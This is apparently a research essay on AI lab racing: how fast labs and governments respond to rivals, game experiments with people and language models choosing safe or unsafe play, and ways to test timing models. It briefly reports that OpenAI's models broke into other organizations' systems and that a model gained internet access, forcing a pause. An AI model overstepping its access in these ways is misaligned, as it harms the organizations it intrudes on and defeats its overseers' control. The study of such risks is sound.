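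Carelessness is harder to detect than capability. On the day of the Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems. Basu's summary of that report implies a detection lag of months between the warnings and their publication. A list of releases or a benchmark score would not have revealed the warnings.

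### How long governments take

Governments have restricted products quickly when they already had the power to do so. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems on February 4, 2025, 15 days after the release of R1. The Czech cybersecurity agency issued its warning about DeepSeek on July 10, nearly six months after the release, and the government adopted a similar restriction the same month.

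The United States went further in June 2026, when a control order led Anthropic to shut down its newest model service by June 13, according to a headline listed in Caixin's article on the launch of Opus 5, *Anthropic发新模型Opus 5 性能接近Fable 5价格砍半* (2026). The model was apparently Fable 5, which The News International describes as temporarily unavailable after US officials worried that foreign military intelligence might use it. The interruption was over by July 24, so it lasted about six weeks at most. Anthropic normally gives customers months of notice before withdrawing a model, but it can evidently act much faster when a government orders it to.

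New laws take longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose AI models during the negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, five years and three months after its proposal.

California moved faster with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. That one-year timeline doesn't include Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Other proposals stall for long periods. In June 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep federal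 agencies from using AI from rival powers. It had still not passed in August 2026.

In an 18-month takeoff like the one in Gan's main calibration, a law on California's schedule would arrive with six months left, and one on Europe's schedule after the takeoff had ended. A government that wanted to influence such a race would have to pass its law beforehand or rely on existing powers, such as export controls and procurement rules.

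### Observed times by type of decision

The table separates responses to rivals from responses to other events, as far as the evidence allows. Rows that give the length of a pause or the gap between two versions do not show how long the decision took.

| Decision | Observed time | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's frontier releases, 2024–2026 | Median of 1 week after a rival's | Partly rivals, according to Zhang and colleagues |
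| Claude Opus 5 after Kimi K3 | 8 days | Unproven; also fits Anthropic's usual pace |
| List prices after DeepSeek R1 | Hardly any change in 8 weeks | No visible response to the rival |
| OpenAI's return to open weights after R1 | 10 weeks to announce, 28 weeks to release | Partly a rival, according to Taboga |
| Closing a leading developer's advantage | About 60% closed in a year | Rivals' continuing development |
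| Moonshot's halt to new subscriptions | Within 4 days | Internal: too little serving capacity |
| Building a large data center | 4 to 12 months from construction to first use | Long-term plans to expand |
| Major revisions of safety frameworks | 8 to 16 months apart | Mixed: own experience and the conduct of rivals |
| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | Lasted 2 weeks | Apparently internal: a review of safety rules |
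| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | Lasted 11 days | Internal: a model gained internet access |
| Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 | Lasted 6 weeks at most | A US government order |
| Australia's restriction on DeepSeek | 15 days after R1 | A foreign lab's release |
| California's SB 53 | 1 year from bill to force | Legislators, after an earlier veto |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | 5 years and 3 months from the Act's proposal to enforcement | Legislators, who added them during negotiations |

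## How people and AI agents revise their choices in experiments

The public record shows when a company changed course but seldom why, and it can't show what the company would have done if its rival had been slower. In an experiment, researchers can run the same game with many pairs of people and change only how quickly the players can respond. The games last minutes and the players risk a few pounds or dollars, so applying the results to companies takes some care.

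### One minute, divided into rounds

Friedman and Oprea had students play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 60 seconds at a time, with a new partner in each game. Mutual cooperation always paid 10, and cooperating with a defector always paid 0. The payoffs for defecting against a cooperator (T) and for mutual defection (P) varied. In the continuous version, students saw each other's choices as they happened and could switch at any moment. A second version split the minute into eight rounds, and students learned each other's choices only at the end of each round. In a third, they made a single choice for the whole minute.

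The table shows the share of time that the median pair spent in mutual cooperation, leaving out each student's first 12 games.

| Payoffs | Continuous | Eight rounds | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 14, P = 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| T = 18, P = 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| T = 14, P = 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 18, P = 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Depending on the payoffs, players cooperated often or not at all when the game had eight rounds, but the payoffs hardly affected cooperation in continuous play. Misjudging the payoffs may therefore distort a forecast about slow labs more than one about fast labs.

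In continuous play, students took a median of 0.62 seconds, about 1% of the game's length, to respond to a defection. The computer picked the opening moves at random, yet 95% of the pairs that didn't start in mutual cooperation eventually reached it, typically within three seconds. When a student broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds, the same student returned to it first in 82% of cases. Partners responded so quickly that a student who defected or returned to cooperation first nearly always gained or lost less than one cent by doing so.

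Most of these students changed their actions but not their strategy, which was to cooperate until the last few seconds and to defect sooner if the other player did.

Friedman and Oprea then divided the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 rounds, using the payoffs in the table's second row. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the rounds got shorter, and with one-second rounds it came close to its level in continuous time.

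In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues tested whether it matters that players know when a fast game will end. Each of the 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, played 23 games, each with a different partner, and could switch actions six or seven times a second. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, while others ended at random, after 20 or 60 seconds on average.

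In the 60-second games, people cooperated about two thirds of the time whether or not they knew when the game would end. In the 20-second games, they cooperated 63% of the time when they knew and 52% when they didn't. Pedro Dal Bó had found the opposite in 2005 in games with slow, separate rounds. When his games averaged two rounds, people cooperated 28% of the time with a random ending and 13% with a known one.

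Speed alone may not explain the contrast. Bigoni and colleagues did not run a slow version of their experiment, and Dal Bó's games averaged only two to four choices per player. A 20-second game allowed about 125 choices, according to an earlier version of the Bigoni paper (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011).

Bigoni and colleagues explain the low figure of 52% by how slowly people changed strategy between games. In every version, people gradually gave up defection for conditional cooperation, but they did so most slowly when games were short and ended at random. A game that stops after three seconds can make defection look profitable, so players need many games to learn which strategy earns more. In a further version, the researchers used the same mixture of lengths but announced each one in advance. They concluded that unpredictable endings slowed learning more than varied lengths did.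 Labs in a race of unknown length would get similarly unreliable feedback and have far fewer races to learn from.

Players also defected later as they gained experience. In the 60-second games with a known ending, cooperating pairs stopped cooperating 5.8 seconds before the end in their first eight games and 3.4 seconds before it in their last seven. In experiments with slow rounds, by contrast, experienced players usually defect earlier. Backward induction evidently influences players less when a partner can respond almost at once.

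All of these games had two players, but *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment* gave groups of four people ten minutes to contribute to a common pot, either continuously or at ten set times. Continuous play helped cooperation less than it had in simpler games, apparently because the groups had trouble coordinating. Five labs that could all respond instantly might have the same trouble.

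### An AI race between strangers

The experiments described so far asked people to play abstract games. Fernández Domingos and Han told their participants that they were running rival technology companies. As in the original race model, a safe choice moved a company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The payoffs for each round also matched that model, so an unsafe choice always earned more in that round than a safe one. From round five on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

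The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online. Many timed out or failed a comprehension test, leaving 338 in the main analysis, with 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

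The experiment's two main predictions, registered before data collection, both failed. The first was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they played unsafe about equally often, in 56.4% and 55.8% of rounds respectively. The second was that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

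People in the 10% version played unsafe in 64.0% of rounds. The difference from the other versions is hard to interpret because the 10% version was added later with a new wave of participants, 69% of whom were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

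With their predictions refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had. In one of their models, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People whose first move was unsafe also tended to play unsafe later.

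The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the model leaves out the player's first move. But after a round in which both chose unsafe, the estimates suggest that the player who was behind was slightly less likely to choose unsafe again.

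These patterns are associations, because nobody assigned the rival's moves at random. Suppose Ann plays unsafe most of the time and Ben copies her. Ann's unsafe move in round five then follows Ben's unsafe move in round four, but Ben's move didn't cause it. Race position has the same problem, since it is the sum of both players' earlier choices.

A second analysis in the paper accounts for each pair's general tendency toward unsafe play. For a player who had just played safe in a level race, a rival's unsafe move then multiplies the odds of unsafe play by 1.3, compared with 1.9 in a similar model without that adjustment. The 1.3 estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect differences between pairs. To measure the response itself, researchers could match people with a computer that sometimes plays unsafe at random.

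### What the fitted copying rule implies

Fernández Domingos and Han also asked whether an evolutionary model could produce the same choices. Its players use Always Safe, Always Unsafe, Conditionally Safe or a fourth strategy, which starts with an unsafe move and then copies the rival's last move. They revise their strategies using the copying rule from the original race model.

Always Safe does badly because the fourth strategy beats it by half a step with only one unsafe move, which carries little risk. When the maximum risk is 90%, Conditionally Safe does best. Against an unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind, so it loses the prize but avoids the setback. That advantage depends on a rule that spares the loser, and a real company whose system failed could not count on being spared.

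The selection intensity β was first set at 2 and the exploration rate μ at 0.02. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports what a reconstruction of the model predicts with these values. The last column of the table shows the result if each strategy made up a quarter of the population. It is 50% at every level of risk because each strategy has a mirror image with safe and unsafe swapped.

| Maximum risk | People's unsafe choices | Model with β = 2, μ = 0.02 | Four equally common strategies |
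|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% | 50% |

The reference model predicts an almost complete switch to safety at high risk, but people showed no such switch. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore raised μ to 0.05 to allow for more noise, and found that β = 0.01 then fitted best. They chose the value of μ themselves, so the data determined only β.

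A β this low makes copying close to random. The next table gives the chance that a player copies someone who earns more.

| Difference in payoff | β = 2 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 88% | just over 50% |
| 10 points | practically certain | 52% |
| 104 points | practically certain | 74% |

The last row is the gap between Always Unsafe and Always Safe when they meet at a maximum risk of 10%. Even with a gap that large, a player with β = 0.01 would fail to copy the more successful rival about a quarter of the time. Small biases can still add up over many revisions, so the fit doesn't show that payoffs are irrelevant. But people's choices were only 6 to 14 percentage points from what four equally common strategies would produce, so a model with enough noise could come close to these three averages even if nobody had copied anyone.

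Participants also had little opportunity to imitate in the way the model describes, because each played one race and saw one rival, and so couldn't compare strategies afterwards and take a better one into another race. The tendency to repeat a rival's last move isn't evidence of such imitation, because a Conditionally Safe player does this in every round without changing strategy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to rivals during a race than that they copy successful strategies between races.

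Other experiments have measured copying more directly. In 2010, Arne Traulsen and colleagues placed people on a virtual grid and found that they changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments Does Not Promote Cooperation in Social Networks* reports a similar pattern. People were more likely to switch to the other strategy when the best-paid person using it earned much more than they did, as the copying rule assumes. But they also switched when all four of their neighbors were using the same strategy as they were, so they had nobody to imitate. These switches became less frequent over time but did not become rare.

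*The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* points out that much of the theory assumes new strategies rarely appear. Letting them appear more often doesn't always bring a model closer to human behavior, though. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, which models bargaining over how to split a sum, a higher mutation rate made the model fit experiments less well.

The exploration rate strongly affects how soon an industry might change. At a disaster risk of 90%, the five labs in the earlier example would take an average of 31 years to move from unsafe to safe conduct if they explored in 1% of their reviews, but about six years if they explored in 5%. Nobody has measured this rate for companies. A student can try something new for one round and lose a few pennies, while a lab that tries a new safety strategy may have to reorganize its staff.

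### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* puts AI models into the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed. Its main comparison covers seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five of them from the companies' smaller, cheaper lines. Each model raced against a copy of itself. Before every choice, it received the current state of the race, the maximum risk and both players' last moves. The study compares 60 records of play per model with 340 from people.

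The table shows how often each population played unsafe in the first five rounds. The last column names the best predictor of unsafe play after the first round in a statistical model trained separately on each population.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Who is ahead, and by how much |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
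| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

The rival's last move scored slightly higher than the maximum risk as a predictor of Opus 5's choices, but only because both copies of the model reacted to the risk in the same way. They played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, a switch that people did not show.

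GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was much less useful for predicting its choices. That move accounted for 7% of the statistical model's predictive weight for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 48% for people. The researchers also sorted everyone's first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People's play included all eleven, while Opus 5's included only two, both of which began with a safe move from each player.

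A change of wording could also reverse a model's behavior. The researchers gave some models one of six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no correlation with unsafe play.

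It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Larger models may do better.

Races with three to five copies of the same model didn't show a steady effect of competition either. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 16% of decisions with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so in 83% to 87% of decisions. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so even a clear trend would have been hard to explain.

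These agents stand in for companies but lack most of what makes companies slow. They have no staff to persuade, no contracts to break and no computing power on order, and they can reverse course in the next round without penalty. A company's strategy also wouldn't normally depend on one sentence about its executive. Racing copies of one model against each other also removes the differences between rivals. *Humans Are More Diverse* warns that the game doesn't fully model a real AI company. Its results would apply more directly to a company that let such an agent make its decisions.

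Unlike Nishimoto and colleagues, the researchers also didn't vary the reaction lag, so the study can't show how delay affects the agents.

### From a minute to two years

Friedman and Oprea's results could be converted to a two-year race if only the ratio of reaction lag to race length mattered. Their students' typical reaction took 1% of the game, which would be about a week. Each round of the eight-round game would be a lag of three months. Each round of the four-round game, in which cooperation never got started, would be a lag of six months. OpenAI took about 28 weeks to release open weights after DeepSeek's R1, and a lab that took that long to respond to a rival's cut in safety would have a lag of more than six months.

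This conversion assumes that labs resemble the students in other ways. The students saw their partner's choice without error, could reverse their own by pressing a key, and knew exactly when the game would end. They had also played a dozen games before the ones that Friedman and Oprea mainly analyzed, whereas labs may race to AGI only once. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants were closer to labs in having a single race and not knowing its length.

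None of these experiments tested decisions debated by a company's board, safety team and sales department. A company might take longer than a student to notice a rival's change, but it could also prepare its response in advance and think harder about the consequences. The finding that quick responses help two rivals cooperate is more likely to apply to companies than any particular percentage is, because a shorter lag gives a cheater less time to benefit on any time scale. The fitted values of β and μ are much less likely to apply, because they depend on the points in one game and on how often people in that game acted unpredictably.

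The round-based games also can't separate the effects of slow detection from those of slow response, the two parts of the reaction lag, because both depend on the length of a round. When a round of an eight-round game ended, a student learned what the partner had done and could respond in the next round. Friedman and Oprea suggested testing delays in carrying out a switch, and temporary lock-ins that keep a player from switching at all. Either would better represent a lab that learns of a rival's move within a day but needs five months to act on it.

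## How a timing assumption can be tested against real conduct

Suppose a lab announces that it will halve its safety testing, and six months later it wins several large customers with its next model. If labs commit early and change slowly, its rivals go on testing as much as before. If conduct spreads by imitation, rivals cut their own testing one lab at a time, after the first lab wins those customers. If labs respond to each other at once, rivals change course within days of the announcement, before anyone knows whether testing less will help the first lab win customers.

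### Where the predictions differ

| View | When a lab changes after a rival's move | What the change depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | Not during the race | Nothing the rival does |
| Imitation | Once the rival's results are in | How much better the rival is doing |
| Continuous response | As soon as the lab learns of the move | Who is ahead, how great the danger is, and what labs can see |

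One way to test the timing assumptions is to compare how leading and following labs respond to the same news. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader slows down while the firm behind it races to catch up. If real labs behave this way, the same news should have opposite effects on a leader and a follower. In the imitation models, the copying rule depends only on payoffs, not on whether a lab is ahead or behind, and a committed lab ignores the news.

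Some conduct fits more than one timing assumption. In the imitation models, a Conditionally Safe lab responds to its rival's last move after one round, so a quick response doesn't refute imitation. Labs in these models imitate each other's rules, so to test imitation a researcher would have to see a lab replace its rule. A lack of response is also ambiguous, because in Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium a firm that sees its rival slow down keeps racing even though it could respond at once.

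The date on which labs learn of a move can also help show whether a rival was reacting to it. OpenAI kept GPT-4 hidden for seven months after training it. Barring leaks, a rival that changed course during those months could not have been reacting to GPT-4, but it could have been reacting to something both labs faced, such as a new generation of chips.

### Reactions that only look like reactions

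Labs can leave the same record whether they follow one another or follow the same events. The economist Charles Manski calls this the reflection problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. Observers who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both, however many movements they watched.

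A formal version comes from Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. Applied to labs, it says that a lab's speed equals

f × (average speed of the industry) + s × z,

where z stands for outside conditions such as the supply of chips, s for how strongly labs respond to those conditions, and f for how strongly they follow each other. If all labs face the same z, they all move at speed sz/(1 − f). Now suppose better chips raise z by 1 and every lab speeds up by 2. Perhaps labs ignore each other (f = 0, s = 2), or perhaps they follow each other (f = 0.5, s = 1). The data are the same in both cases, but a regulator who slowed one lab would slow the others only in the second.

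Manski also shows that researchers can't tell from data on behavior whose behavior people respond to. A researcher who tries OpenAI, Google and Moonshot in turn as the rival Anthropic responds to will probably find one that seems to fit. The researcher has to use other evidence to list the rivals, and should do so before looking at the dates.

The order in which two labs act does not by itself show whether the second was responding to the first. If both labs receive new chips in January and one always tests its models for a month longer, it will release a month later every time, even if it ignores its rival.

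In the marketplace data of Zhang and colleagues, an existing version's share of revenue typically falls by about 23% in the four weeks after a rival releases a comparable model. But the share fell by about 21% even in the 310 four-week windows that had no comparable release nearby, so the 23% fall can't simply be read as the effect of the release. Releases come so often that their effects overlap. A lab that changes course in May will likewise have seen several rival moves since March, and one can't tell from the timing alone which of them mattered.

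Zhang and colleagues also tried to use DeepSeek's cheap models of early 2025 to measure how buyers respond to prices. When they repeated the calculation for 26 eight-week windows across the whole period, the result for the DeepSeek window was ordinary. The method had picked up a lasting relationship between price and market share that had nothing to do with DeepSeek. Any claim that labs reacted to an event needs the same check on dates when nothing special happened.

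The available record poses other obstacles. Public dates show when a lab announced or finished something, but seldom when it decided to do it. A weekly record can't show which of two releases in the same week came first. There are also only a few leading labs and one history to observe, so researchers can't repeat events to see which results were luck, as they can with a simulation.

### How much a one-week gap shows

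The median frontier release from Anthropic came one week after a rival's. Whether that is a short time depends on how often rivals release. If they release at random at an average rate of q a year, the time since their last release has a median of

ln 2/q years.

The 22 rival releases in this panel came over 116 weeks, or about 9.9 a year. At that rate, random timing would give a median gap of about 3.7 weeks, and Anthropic's one-week gap was roughly a quarter of that. If there had been 22 releases a year, the median would be about 1.6 weeks, and a one-week gap would not be unusual.

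Anthropic had only eight releases in the panel, and the median of eight numbers can be low by chance. If a rival release in the same week counts as a gap of zero, random timing would produce a median of one week or less about 8% of the time. If only releases from earlier weeks count, that figure falls to about 0.5%. The result is therefore either suggestive or strong, depending on whether same-week releases count.

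The comparison also depends on how a frontier model is defined. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues count 62 frontier versions over a similar period, rather than 30. If rivals accounted for the same share of those, they released about 21 a year, and the benchmark falls to 1.7 weeks. Anthropic's own gap would also have to be recalculated, because adding rival releases can only shorten it.

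The benchmark also assumes that rivals release at a steady rate. If they released twice as often in the months when Anthropic was busiest, the right comparison for those months would be 1.8 weeks.

Real labs don't release at random either. A developer that saves up improvements until they justify a launch, as in Zhang and colleagues' theory, releases at regular intervals. Suppose Anthropic and one rival each released every 15 weeks, with Anthropic always a week behind. The eight short gaps would then all come from one coincidence in their schedules, so they wouldn't be eight independent observations.

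A better benchmark would use the real release dates. A researcher could move all of Anthropic's releases later by the same number of weeks, wrap any that pass the end of the period back to the start, and recalculate the median gap for every possible shift. This keeps the spacing of each company's releases and removes only the link between the two schedules. In the 15-week example, about one shift in 15 would reproduce the one-week gap, and that fraction is the right measure of how surprising the gap is.

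Researchers can also compare, for each release, the time since the last rival release with the time until the next one. A lab that responds to its rivals should release soon after them more often than soon before them. If the two gaps are equally short, it is more likely that the releases share a cause or that the labs are all responding to each other.

The one-week median is modest evidence that Anthropic's releases cluster with its rivals' and much weaker evidence that Anthropic was reacting to them. It gives no evidence of how quickly Anthropic would respond if another lab cut back on safety testing.

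### Fitting the past and predicting the future

A model can match the record without being right about why labs act. Economists who build agent-based models, which simulate many individual actors and their combined effects, have argued about this for years. They distinguish calibration from validation. Calibration sets a model's numbers from outside evidence or to hit a chosen target, while validation compares the model's output with the world. Gan calibrated his model to produce a research share of 50%, so that figure can't count as evidence for the model.

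*Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) compares three procedures for calibrating and validating a model. In indirect calibration, modelers first check that the model can reproduce known facts, then keep only the parameter values that reproduce them. In Werker and Brenner's approach, they calibrate first and validate afterwards. "History-friendly" modelers also calibrate first, using case histories and anecdotes from one industry. That suits AI, since most of what outsiders know about labs comes from a few episodes with known dates. But a modeler who builds a rule from OpenAI's response to DeepSeek's R1 can't then use the same episode to test it.

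Windrum and colleagues add in a note that it matters whether one step of a model represents a day, a quarter or a year. This could decide the test for the race models, where a copying lab always responds after one round. If real labs take four months to respond, the model fails when a round is a month but fits fairly well when a round is a quarter. A modeler who can choose the length of a round afterwards can therefore make the model fit almost any result.

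Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, rank a model's empirical success from caricature, through qualitative agreement with the data, to quantitative agreement. Qualitative agreement is too weak a test for timing assumptions, because different assumptions can produce the same pattern. Clustered releases, for example, could come from labs that respond immediately, labs that imitate, or labs that had committed to their plans and all bought the same chips.

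Zhang and colleagues' work on model versions shows how much harder prediction is than fitting. Their formula predicts how fast a version loses market share in each of twelve uses, such as programming or translation. They compared the predicted rates with measured ones, and a slope of 1 between them would mean the formula is right on average.

| Information used for the prediction | Slope | 95% range |
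|---|---|---|
| Buyers' sensitivity to capability from data up to May 2025, tested on the full sample | 0.96 | 0.77 to 1.10 |
| The same, tested only on versions released after May 2025 | 1.03 | 0.63 to 1.38 |
| Everything from the earlier period, as a real forecaster would need | 1.38 | 0.48 to 2.22 |

The test in the middle row is a real success, but it still uses the later period's growth in capability, which nobody knew in May 2025. Without that information, the formula even predicted that aging versions would gain share in finance, and Zhang and colleagues call this last test uninformative. Their data cover hundreds of versions, and nobody has data on nearly as many changes of safety policy.

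Models of AI companies have mostly not reached the stage of prediction. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate six AI developers that reset their budgets every month. Each change takes full effect only in the third month, to represent the time a company needs to carry out a decision. They assumed this lag, and describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict. Han and colleagues, in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose using experiments and field data to calibrate models of mixed groups of humans and AI systems. For AI labs and regulators, however, they suggest scenario analysis, experiments and simulations with language models, none of which would involve observing an actual lab.

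### A study that could separate the views

A study would start with a record of labs' releases, price changes, safety-policy revisions, pauses and large orders of computing power. Each entry would need the date of the event, the date rivals could first have known about it, and the earliest and latest dates the lab could have made the decision. Researchers would treat each kind of decision separately, because a lab that responds to a rival's release in two weeks may take a year to rewrite a safety policy.

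They could then estimate the hazard, or rate, of each decision. A simple version is

h = h₀ × e^(aM + bL + cC).

Here h₀ is the lab's usual rate, which depends on how long ago it last made such a change. M is 1 if a rival has moved recently and 0 otherwise, L is the lab's lead or deficit, and C stands for events that affect everyone, such as new chips, a new law or a widely reported accident. If a is 0.69, a rival's move doubles the rate. Early commitment implies that a is zero. If labs respond according to their position, the effect of M should also change with L, so the equation needs one more term.

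The published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide a small example. Between each company's first version and February 2026, the three companies had a combined 76 months in which they could have made a major revision, and they made five. In 32 of those months, a rival had published a new version within the previous three months. If rivals' new versions made no difference, about two of the five revisions should fall in those 32 months. Only one did, OpenAI's in April 2025. If a rival's new version tripled the rate of revision for three months, the chance of seeing one or none would be only about 4%.

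Widening the window from three months to six reverses the result. Of the 76 months, 59 now fall within six months after a rival's version, and all five revisions happened in those months. The companies now seem to follow each other every time, whereas with the three-month window they seemed to ignore each other. With either window, chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme nearly 30% of the time. Five revisions are too few to show whether the companies respond to each other, and a researcher who chose the window after seeing the dates could argue for either answer.

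Forecasts registered in advance would remove that freedom. Before the next rival release, supporters of each view would publish the probability that Anthropic will release a frontier model within two weeks of it. If Anthropic's releases were timed at random at its past rate, the probability would be 13%. Suppose supporters of the continuous-response view forecast 50%. The model that gave higher probabilities to what happened would gain support. If 50% is right, the evidence should favor it by 20 to 1 after about eight rival releases, and if 13% is right, after about ten. At the rate in the panel, that many releases would take roughly a year.

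Weak reactions would take much longer to detect. If the true figure were 25%, the same confidence would require about 56 rival releases, or nearly six years. Rival releases that come close together would add less information than these calculations assume, so the actual waits would be longer. For safety policies, which companies revise about once a year, forecasts may not settle the question before the race ends.

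Other kinds of evidence could make up for some of this. Manski lists experiments and people's own explanations alongside data on behavior. Interviews with staff could show whether a lab discussed a rival's move when making its decision, although the lab may prefer to say that it acted on principle. An outside auditor could also keep sealed records of when a model was ready for release and when the board first discussed a change of policy. If the auditor opened them a year later, researchers could see how long labs had held finished models and whether rivals' launches prompted their release.

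### What would count against each view

The early-commitment view treats some of a lab's decisions as fixed, such as the share of computing power it spends on capability research. If labs repeatedly changed these decisions soon after a rival's move, that would be evidence against the view. OpenAI's pause of September 2026 isn't evidence of this kind, because OpenAI was responding to an accident of its own.

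Labs that changed strategy before their rivals' results were known, or while earning more than anyone they could have copied, would be evidence against imitation. Anthropic may be an example, since it gave up its unconditional promise to pause and explained the decision by the state of the race. But the imitation models allow for occasional random changes, so it would take several such cases to refute them.

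Late responses are the most informative cases for testing continuous response. A lab that never responds to a rival's move may not care about it, but if it responds seven months later, the move evidently mattered and something other than indifference caused the delay. OpenAI's return to open weights, 28 weeks after R1, would be evidence against instant response if R1 prompted it. It would also be evidence against continuous response if leaders and followers reacted to the same news in the same way.

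The results may differ by type of decision. Labs might change their release plans quickly, copy one another's business models, and be nearly committed to their data center purchases. A model of the race would then need several lags, and the lag that matters most for safety might be the hardest to measure.

### When the data cannot choose

Manski recommends starting with what can be concluded from the data alone and then adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see which assumptions each conclusion requires. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

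For example, OpenAI announced its return to open weights ten weeks after R1 and released the weights 18 weeks after that. These dates alone don't establish how long OpenAI took to respond to R1, because it might already have been planning the release. If one assumes that R1 prompted the decision, OpenAI took at most ten weeks to decide and between 18 and 28 weeks to carry the decision out. If one also assumes that OpenAI announced the plan as soon as it had decided, the estimates narrow to exactly ten and 18 weeks, but they are less likely to be right because they depend on both assumptions.

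The same approach works for the conclusions of a race model. The next table reverses the earlier calculation of the longest workable lag in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the same payoffs and discount rate. It shows how long the race must last on average for the threat of retaliation to keep both labs acting safely. The last column adds the prize of 10, which an undetected cheater wins in full.

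| Reaction lag | Shortest average race, no prize | Shortest average race, with prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 months |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 13 months |
| 7 months | 11 months | 23 months |
| 16 months | 29 months | 47 months |

For someone who expects the race to last two years on average, the threat works at any lag up to seven months, though only barely at seven, and fails at 16 months, with or without the prize. For someone who expects the race to last six months on average, the threat works at a lag of two weeks and fails at seven months. At three months, whether it works depends on the prize.

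Windrum and colleagues report a referee's suggestion that a model is good enough for a policy question if every model the evidence hasn't ruled out gives the same answer. In the two-year race, researchers who can't tell whether the lag is two weeks or seven months can still agree that retaliation could deter cheating. They would learn more by finding out whether labs take seven months or sixteen to respond to a cut in a rival's safety testing than by measuring the gaps between releases more precisely.
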